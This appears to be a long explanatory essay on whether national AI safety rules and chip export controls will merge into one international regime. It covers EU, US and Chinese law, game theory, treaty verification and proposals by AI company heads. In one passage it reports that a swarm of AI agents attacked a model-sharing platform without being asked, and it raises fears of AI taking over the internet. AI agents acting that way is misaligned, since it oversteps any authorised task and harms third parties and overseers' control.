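# Will national AI safety rules and export controls become one international regime?

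## What the regimes are and what it would mean for them to become one

Governments regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through safety rules and export controls. Safety rules require the companies that build and sell AI systems to do things such as test models for dangerous abilities, report serious accidents and label synthetic videos. Export controls forbid companies from sending certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. For AI, these controls have mostly covered the specialised chips that the systems run on and the machines that make those chips, though governments have begun to treat the models themselves as something to control.

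Nearly all of these rules are national or, in the European Union's case, regional, but the industry operates across borders. A developer in California can train a model on chips made in Taiwan, run it in a data centre in Ireland and sell access to customers in Seoul, so several governments have some claim to regulate what it does. Their separate rules might merge into one international regime, form rival blocs, or merge in some areas and stay separate in others.

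A regime is the set of rules, procedures and bodies by which one or more states govern an activity. Regimes converge when they grow more alike in the form of their rules, their binding force, or both. They become a single regime only when common rules bind all the main AI powers (at a minimum the United States, China and the EU) and those powers have agreed on how to check compliance and enforce the rules. Regimes can converge for decades without reaching that point. Traffic codes, for example, are similar across most of the world, but no international body enforces them.

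### Chips, training and data centres

An AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer combines these weights with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. Training means finding good values for the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast body of text or images.

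Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is an enormous amount of it. The chips that matter for AI, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), can do thousands of these calculations at once. Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). That would take one chip about 318 years, or 2,000 chips about 58 days. So developers put thousands of chips in one building, a data centre, with the electricity, cooling and cabling to run them together. The processing capacity this supplies is usually called compute.

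Governments probably started with hardware in large part because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, while a file of model weights can cross a border in an afternoon. But a developer can use a chip without owning it or even being in the same country. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish the private clusters on which companies train models from cloud regions, the local groups of data centres through which a provider rents computing to others.

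Compute also gives lawmakers a crude way to specify which models a law covers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, which is awkward to define in a statute. It is easier to set a threshold for the number of operations used in training. South Korea and three American states have all set it at 10²⁶.

### AI law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has one general statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and binds companies directly. It bans some practices, sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most advanced models. The AI Office, a body inside the European Commission, has had power to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency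 requirements* (2026). It can request information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show compliance. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

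The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The main federal instrument for reviewing frontier models before release is an executive order of 2 June 2026, which lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days beforehand. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause saying that the order must not be read as authority for a compulsory licence.

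Binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026, and both of those laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and public bodies then check their claims, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains. The United States has not yet settled whether it will have a single domestic regime. The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind, and a federal bill was still under revision at the start of December 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

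China has no single AI law either. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, takes the lead in governing public-facing services, through binding rules on synthetic media from 2022, generative AI from 2023 and labelling from September 2025. Services that regulators think could shape public opinion must register before launch, as Chee (2026) notes in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* The Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above these rules, has contained an AI clause since January 2026. The top corporate fine under that law is 10 million yuan, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed* (2025), far less than 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover. Registration seems to give regulators more power than the fine does, since an unregistered service cannot lawfully open to the public.

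### How an export control works

The United States controls exports of AI hardware through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS (2020) lists four questions an exporter has to answer: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will use it for.

The exporter can look up the answers to the first two questions. The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a code and a reason for control. The exporter checks that reason against the destination in a chart of countries and, if they match, needs a licence unless a published exception applies. Items not on the list usually don't need one. A sale that the chart would allow can still need a licence because of the buyer or the use. On 23 November 2026, for instance, Commerce added Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore,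 and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, a register of buyers who face special restrictions.

A licence requirement lets officials decide which exports to allow, and they can approve many. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

What makes the American system unusual in its effects is how far it reaches beyond American territory. BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for foreign companies, describes several routes:

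- An American item stays under the regulations after it leaves the country. Sending it on from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and may need an American licence. Releasing controlled source code to a national of another foreign country counts too.
- A foreign product falls under the regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value (10% for countries that Washington designates as supporters of terrorism). A $100,000 server with $30,000 of such parts is in; with $20,000 it is generally out, though some items get no such allowance. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence for that destination, so the same server can be in on its way to one country and out on its way to another.
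- A product with no American parts at all can still fall under the regulations if American technology lies behind it, or behind the factory that made it. This is the foreign direct product rule. In its basic form it covers only certain destinations and only items that would face national security controls if they came from the United States.

A Taiwanese or Dutch company can therefore break American law while operating entirely outside the United States. It risks a fine and the loss of its right to receive American exports, which may be the worse penalty for a firm in the chip industry. Renting out computing power is harder to control because no chip changes hands. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on that gap on 16 November 2026.

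### Who gains from a wider membership

Safety rules generally work better the more countries adopt them, and they don't depend on keeping any country out. Suppose three countries make developers check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a fourth does not. A developer in the fourth can release a dangerous model without checking it, and the harm can reach all four. Companies in the fourth country also save the cost of testing, which tempts the other three to loosen their rules.

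Export controls, by contrast, are meant to deny an item to someone. If China joined the American-led controls on advanced chips as an equal member, it is hard to see what they would still deny, or to whom. The two governments could instead agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists, much as nuclear suppliers restrict enrichment equipment, but that would be a non-proliferation regime. They could also each accept a cap on their compute and let the other inspect, which would be arms control. Either agreement would be a different kind of regime rather than an extension of the present export controls.

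The distinction between safety rules and export controls is not perfectly clear. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that when China proposed in October 2026 to put 23 AI technologies on its own control list, its commerce ministry cited misuse by non-state actors among its reasons. Every government could in principle join a control aimed only at such actors.

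Export controls can still converge among the states that supply the goods, as they did long before AI. Many items are on the American list because groups of supplier states have agreed to control them. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all deny the same machines to the same Chinese buyers, their regimes have converged but the world is more divided, so this kind of alignment is evidence for blocs rather than for one international regime.

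It looks that way from outside. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) reports that an official named Chen accused certain nations of using national security as a pretext to limit other countries' access to advanced equipment, in a text the Cyberspace Administration published in September 2026. That summer, China had launched its own AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai with about thirty countries.

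### A ladder of convergence

Between complete separation and full merger there are at least four rungs, and each costs a state more of its freedom to act alone.

1. Similar rules. States write rules that resemble each other and owe each other nothing. The EU and China both require labels on AI-generated content, a likeness that the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026) singles out. Nothing in it obliges a regulator in Beijing to accept a label that satisfies Brussels.
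2. Mutual recognition. Each state keeps its own rules but accepts another's tests or approvals as sufficient. The nearest example is inside the United States, and it runs only one way. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the mechanism: a state agency designates a federal standard at least roughly as strict as its own, the developer declares that it will follow that standard, and compliance with it then counts as compliance with the state's rule. In California and New York this covers only the reporting of serious incidents; Illinois extends it to safety plans and audits. Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive law for the states to recognise.
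3. Common rules with national enforcement. There is one text and there are many enforcers. National authorities police the AI Act's bans and transparency duties for most AI systems, although the AI Office handles some, including those that a general-purpose model's own provider builds.
4. One institution with powers of its own. For the general-purpose models themselves, the AI Office investigates and the Commission imposes the fines. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, where enforcement through 27 national authorities has been slow and uneven.

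The upper two rungs have AI examples only because EU members had already spent decades building a common legislature, court and executive. The United States and China share no such institutions. The EU's experience is therefore good evidence that AI rules can work in these forms, but very weak evidence that rivals will adopt them. A single regime could take either form, provided that all the main powers belonged to it and had agreed on how to check each other's compliance.

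AI rules that look alike often differ in legal force, which is harder to see. Prabhakar and colleagues compared eight jurisdictions and recorded legal force separately, because a detailed recommendation and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. The EU has had an AI statute since 2024 and Japan since 2025, but the Japanese act sets no fines for private companies. The government can only request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance.

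Government testing of frontier models is perhaps a clearer example. Officials in both Washington and Brussels can now examine these models, so the two would score the same on a checklist. But developers may decline in Washington, while refusing in Brussels can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement can also change while the duty stays the same. The EU's duties for these developers applied from August 2025, but the European Commission explains that its enforcement powers did not apply for the first year.

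### A question that evidence could answer

The question "will there be one regime?" is nearly impossible to test, because a believer can always say that it is coming later. No single regime existed in December 2026, so evidence can only show the direction of change. It can show on which subjects and between which states AI rules have moved up the ladder, and whether their force has risen along with their form.

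A treaty that held the United States and China to the same limits, with inspection, would be strong evidence of one regime. If allies recognised each other's safety rules and tightened export controls on rivals, that would point to separate blocs. If the main powers aligned their rules on incident reporting but not on chips, that would suggest a partly joined arrangement.

Five tests are relevant. The first is whether shared markets make safety rules alike, in how strongly they bind firms as well as in form, since the same firms sell the same models in many countries. The second is whether the supply chains for compute behave like ordinary trade, which is doubtful where only a few suppliers in the world can perform a step. Many of those suppliers are in countries allied to the United States, so the third is whether the allies' export controls match American ones. The fourth, and hardest,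 is whether the United States and China are moving towards common rules, since a regime without either of them would not be single in any useful sense. The fifth is whether merger or division changes the risk of conflict, which is more about whether a single regime is desirable than whether it will emerge.

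## The case that one regime will emerge

People who expect a single regime mostly appeal to self-interest. Separate rules leave every government exposed to dangers that start in other countries. Advanced chips come from so few suppliers that those suppliers could sell only to countries with adequate safety rules. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the leading AI developers, each published a plan that starts with American rules and extends them abroad.

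### Why self-interested states might accept common rules

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, set out the general theory in *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about why international economic cooperation could outlast American dominance. Keohane assumed that states look after their own interests and that no world government can make them keep their promises. Such states may want the same outcome but fail to reach it because each suspects that the others won't do their part. A regime gives its members information about each other and saves them from negotiating every question from scratch. It also discourages them from breaking promises, because a state that does so loses a reputation it needs elsewhere. Political scientists call the theory functional because it explains regimes by what they do for their members.

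Suppose the United States and China each choose between strict and lax rules. Strict rules require developers to test dangerous models and slow down if the tests go badly. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American score first.

| | China strict | China lax |
|---|---|---|
| **United States strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States chooses lax rules whatever China does, because they give it 2 instead of 1 if China is lax and 4 instead of 3 if China is strict. China reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when strict rules would have given both 3, a situation that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

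Signing a treaty does not change these scores, so a common regime has to penalize cheating enough to make it score lower than compliance. A government gains one point by cheating on a compliant partner, so the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed one. The penalty therefore has to exceed two points if inspectors would catch half of all violations, and ten points if they would catch one in ten.

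No court can impose a penalty like that on a great power. In practice, the threat is that the other side will go back to lax rules too, and the cheater will lose a point a year for as long as the breakdown lasts. That threat may be enough if cheating is detected quickly and both governments expect to deal with each other for decades. It fails if one of them can cheat unnoticed for three years and gain a lead that nobody can close.

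The scores could also change as AI becomes more dangerous. If racing ahead alone were so risky that it was worth only 2.5 to the racer, each government would prefer strict rules as long as the other had them too. The regime would then mainly have to reassure its members, which is much easier than punishing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the danger is growing quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI systems have been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer of 2026. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

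Donald Trump, however, rejected a slowdown that September because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. Someone who believes that would still give the lone racer a 4.

### Whether rivals could check on each other

Reassurance and penalties both depend on knowing what the other side is doing. Some rules are easy to check. If a treaty required only that companies test models before selling them, a rival government could buy access to each new model and test it again. But recent worries are largely about models still in development, which a foreign government can't see from outside. Business Today reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now wants safety work to cover that stage, whereas older company policies dealt mostly with finished models.

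In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, describes what a verified limit on AI training would require. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres, restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and let rival states verify all of these measures.

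The regime has to act before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models fit in about one terabyte of storage, so a government that deleted such a model could not prove that no copies remained.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow end, and less than 3 × 10²² at the fast end.

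*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system and compares it to income tax. Legislators define what is taxable, employers withhold the money in advance, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. For AI, governments would set limits on training, chips with built-in caps would stop most violations, and auditors would check usage logs and supply chains. The paper acknowledges that some of this hardware is not ready.

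The technology needed to verify a treaty may not be ready for a long time. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assesses twenty hardware mechanisms for checking on AI development. Ansari rates cloud billing records and coarse measurements of electricity use as workable now. Software has also distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on users who were trying to hide their training. A treaty between rivals would most need meters built into the chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, which are among the least mature mechanisms. One estimate that Ansari cites is that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. By that estimate, if work began now, they would be in wide use by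 the early or middle 2030s.

Better instruments would still leave the political problem that inspections can expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Data centres present the same difficulty, because the logs that would prove a company innocent could also reveal its methods.

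The article proposes a weaker bargain in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them, but does not have to cap them. Even this is plausible only while neither side expects a lasting lead, since a government that expects to stay ahead gains little by telling its rival about its plans. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 has no verification.

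Keohane's theory explains well why governments would want common rules on AI, but it is much weaker on how they could get them in time.

### Chips as the price of admission

Fear of accidents is not the only possible motive for joining. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a scheme around the desire for chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions:

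1. Domestic regulation. Governments require developers to give notice of frontier training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Notice could later become a requirement for approval in advance.
2. An International AI Agency, on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It sets standards, checks whether members meet them and helps to share the benefits of AI.
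3. A Secure Chips Agreement, on the pattern of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency has found compliant. A state that fails can qualify again by putting things right.
4. A joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together.

The third institution matters most to this case because it would turn export controls from a way of holding China back into a reward for any country that accepts inspection. It would also need only a few founding countries. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Those chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers couldn't evade the agreement for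 long by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon falls behind the next. The five countries would also have a reason to enforce it, since a country with lax rules and plenty of chips would undercut their companies much as a tax haven does.

A state would join such a scheme if

**A + S > C + L**

where A is the value of the chips it could not get otherwise, S is the safety it gains from other members' compliance, C is the cost of the rules and inspections, and L is the value of any lead it gives up.

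For Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, A is large and L is close to zero. Belfield expects both to resent the conditions, but they would probably accept them. The United States doesn't need the agreement to get chips, and it has the biggest lead to lose. It holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 15% for China and about 5% for the EU, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). So access can't explain why the United States would submit to the agency. It would have to care a lot about S, or write the rules so that C was small.

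For China, the answer depends on how many good chips it can make. If it could make all it needed, A would be zero and the offer would be worthless. Belfield judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Barnett also doubts that a rival way of making chips will appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. If they are right, the offer will keep some value for a while.

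But the offer loses value the longer it takes to arrive. Belfield concedes that withholding chips encourages the excluded country to build its own supply, and Ansari warns that the few suppliers who control the market could lose that control at about the time the verification hardware is ready. The incentive also depends on outsiders going without chips. The Commerce Department's approvals of chip sales to China could undermine it, because China has less reason to admit international inspectors if it can buy chips under an American licence.

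Belfield does not expect China to join at the start. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely, given the rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the export controls and allied fears of espionage. The most detailed design for a single regime would therefore start as a bloc of allies.

### Three plans that start in Washington

The company leaders' plans depend less on a grand treaty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei called for an American regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Democracies would then form a coalition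 with compatible standards, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

In September he added a sequence for slowing development down:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
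- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei says that these steps need not happen strictly in order. The first is attractive because it avoids some of the hardware problem, since an evaluator inside a company can see things that a power meter can't detect. But it works only where a company or its government lets the evaluator in, and it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington letting the other's evaluators work in its best laboratory.

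In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Companies would at first volunteer their AI models for review up to 30 days before release. The review could later become a condition of release in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. The review would cover models from any country, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. Other countries would then have to agree on the most important points.

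Altman's plan, also from July, was for an international forum led by the United States. The forum would set standards, and countries that followed them would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), a Portuguese report on his Financial Times article. By September, OpenAI was proposing complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and a shared way to report incidents, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It still wanted the United States to lead.

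Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, with the United States in charge (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). They differ over how much power the American government should have and how to bring other countries in. To attract other countries, Amodei relies heavily on chips, while Altman offers the models themselves. Hassabis relies more on the American market, similar to how the Brussels Effect spreads EU rules through companies that want to sell in Europe.

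Models are probably a weaker incentive than chips, because buyers can switch to other models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that during the roughly eighteen days the order was in force, at least one American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Among US companies using OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models' share of usage rose from roughly 11% before February to more than 30%. Price must explain much of that rise, since leading Chinese models cost 60–90% less than the top American ones. But if American companies can find a substitute, a foreign government that dislikes the forum's rules can too.

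### One regime or an American bloc

All three plans put Washington at the centre. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September proposal, but Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some Western readers had similar doubts. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the June coalition as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci asks why China would negotiate with people who call it a grave danger, and suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* objects that China already has its own AI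 rules, so it has no obvious need to adopt American ones.

Early membership lists look more like blocs than a single regime. Pax Silica, an American-led group, had 24 signatories in the summer of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition to compete with China over AI supply chains. China's new cooperation organisation had 29 founders. AI Central counts only one country in both, Kazakhstan, even though they cover different subjects and a country can join both.

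Supporters of the staged route can reply that international regimes often start small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. By Belfield's count, 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to it. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp have weighed the drawbacks of a central body for AI, such as slowness, but a narrow start is not a fatal one.

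Whether pressure on China brings an agreement closer is harder to judge. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues recommend both developing verification technology and extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. They may be right that a China further behind would concede more for access. But a longer lead also raises L for the United States, which would have more to give up by the time China was ready to sign.

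Whether one of these groups could grow into a single regime depends largely on its terms of entry. Under Belfield's agreement, China could qualify by passing the same inspections as anyone else. Altman's forum would also require compliance for access, but China would have to accept American leadership. Amodei would admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they met the coalition's standards, but those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, and members would defend one another against their adversaries' AI. The Chinese government could accept a safety test much more easily than those terms.

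## The case that rival blocs will keep separate regimes

Even with better terms of entry, the United States and China could turn down an agreement that would make both of them safer, because each has to think about what the other would do with its share of the benefits. This worry about relative gains is the oldest argument for expecting separate regimes, and it applies even if neither government is hostile or mistaken.

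### An agreement that helps both sides can still fail

Keohane's theory assumes that states judge an agreement by whether it will leave them better off. Kenneth Waltz was a leading American realist, meaning he held that states put their own security first. He thought that insecure states instead ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that gains twice as much as they do could use the difference to damage or destroy them. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) uses this argument to reply directly to Keohane. It calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind, whether or not they want to get ahead.

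Grieco's formula for what an agreement is worth to a state is

**U = V − k(W − V)**

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap. Grieco puts k above zero even between allies, and it rises with fear of the partner.

Suppose a treaty slowed AI development and let China catch up a little. The treaty would be worth 25 points to the United States and 60 to China, and both would get nothing without it. If k, the weight the United States gives to China's larger gain, is 0.8, the treaty scores 25 − 0.8 × (60 − 25) = −3 for the United States. The United States therefore refuses, and both countries lose the points they would have gained.

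The gains of 25 and 60 come from *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992), which used them against Grieco. With k at 0.7, the score is +0.5 and the United States signs. Under the formula, a moderately fearful state will accept a gap in its partner's favour, although Grieco's verbal claim sounds as if any such gap would prevent agreement. The prediction therefore depends on k, which nobody can measure.

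Negotiators can also narrow the gap. If China accepted a tighter cap on its data centres, and this moved 10 points to the United States, the United States would gain 35 and China 50, and the American score would be 23. In one of Grieco's examples of such side payments, Sweden helped attract Norway to a proposed Nordic economic arrangement by offering most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

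Side payments are harder to work out for AI because nobody knows in advance who will gain more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that safety research can make systems more capable or easier to deploy. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably would also be useful to an army.

### Whether more players would help

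Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that the effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. A simple version of this argument adds the EU to the example as an outsider that gains nothing. If the United States compares its gain with the average for China and the EU, which is 30, the gap is only 5, and the treaty now scores 25 − 0.8 × 5 = 21. Refusing is also riskier, because China could make the deal with the EU instead.

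But this assumes that the United States worries about the European Union as much as about China. If it worries only about China, the score goes back to −3 however many other countries there are. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still matter when a few states are central, and AI looks like such a case because the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

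In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not depend on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, found that the relative-gains problem can persist among many states if governments compare percentage gains. Comparing percentages would make a large difference here, because if the United States and China each added computing capacity equal to 5% of today's world total, American capacity would grow by about 7% and Chinese capacity by 33%.

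Agreements are also harder to sustain with more members. *A Theory of International Co-operation* proves that, in one kind of prisoner's dilemma, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without an outside enforcer. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may be few enough, but an agreement among 200 lasts only when the gains from it are small.

### Common dangers and old enemies

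Lieshout's more damaging objection is that a state should compare an agreement with what will happen without it. A state may hate that its ally gains more from their alliance, and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example, refusal left both countries at zero. If each would instead lose 20 points in an uncontrolled AI race, the United States would sign, because −3 is better than −20.

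*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks. In its decision matrix, the value of restraint rises from 3 to 5 when deterrence and cooperation are included. Those numbers are judgements, and the case for restraint holds only if the leading governments come to see the danger in the same way.

Cold War history gives some support to critics of realism. Grieco wrote that they should look at military dealings between East and West if they wanted to prove it wrong. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. They also limited missile defences in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to scrap a class of missiles under inspection. So concern about relative gains does not rule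 out arms agreements between enemies.

Limits that look fair to both sides are harder to set for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. By 1972 the American and Soviet arsenals were similar enough for roughly equal limits to look fair. The United States now leads China in computing capacity, so an equal cap would require the United States to give up far more, while a cap that preserved the ratio would require China to accept second place. Rivals can also disarm only so far. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that can save by limiting their military competition, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements between Washington and Beijing politically untenable for now.

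### When great markets want different rules

Even governments that don't fear each other keep different rules, as the United States and the EU have done for genetically modified crops. In *All Politics Is Global*, Daniel Drezner (2007) explains such cases by market size. Companies adapt to the rules of the markets they most need, which gives the governments of large markets power over other countries' standards. When Drezner wrote, only the United States and the EU had that power. In his theory, common rules work if and only if there is a "bargaining core", a set of standards that all the great powers prefer to no agreement.

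Often there is no single international standard, because changing existing rules is expensive. *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham* (Drezner, 2022) gives the example of electrical sockets. Travellers would like a single design, but replacing a country's sockets would cost far more than buying adapters.

The outcome also depends on other countries, as Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007) explains in an otherwise critical response:

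| Great powers | Other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly go along | Common standards |
| Agree | Resist | Club standards, which the powers press on the rest |
| Disagree | Line up behind one power or another | Rival standards |
| Disagree | Want many different things | Sham standards, which nobody can enforce |

Drezner cites genetically modified crops as an example of rival standards and internet content as an example of sham ones. China has since become a third great market. Drezner expected agreement to become rarer as the number of great powers rose. In Cato Unbound's *Thickening Global Government* (2007), he predicted more "forum shopping", in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them, though he allowed that competition might make the bodies work better.

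The prospects for agreement differ across AI issues. The United States, the European Union and China all have reason to stop terrorists from using a model to build a biological weapon, so they could probably agree on some safety tests. They almost certainly could not agree on rules for political content. China registers services that could shape public opinion, while the American constitution protects much of what Chinese censors would remove.

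General declarations look most like Drezner's sham category. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in 2024. In July 2026, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. Drezner's theory gives little reason to count such meetings as progress towards a common regime unless they lead to enforceable duties.

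The theory fits chips less well, because a country that controls a scarce supply has power that does not depend on the size of its market.

If the great powers keep disagreeing, the other countries will decide whether the result is rival blocs or sham standards. The United States and China are both looking for followers. They published competing AI plans in July 2025, and The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* describes each as able to attract allies. The Atlantic Council reports that the White House presented an export programme at India's 2026 AI summit that includes a role for partner countries' leading AI companies.

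Some important countries are avoiding a choice between the blocs. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India are delaying, aligning with different powers on different issues, and mediating between the competing regimes. This is a serious problem for the prediction of two blocs. If most middle-sized countries behave this way, disagreement between the leading powers will produce weak common language and many national rulebooks.

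### Commercial AI and strategic AI

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) distinguishes between kinds of AI rather than groups of countries. "Low AGI" covers commercial systems that companies sell to the public and regulators oversee. "High AGI" covers systems that states develop, mostly in secret, for their armed forces and intelligence services. Max expects useful cooperation only on commercial systems.

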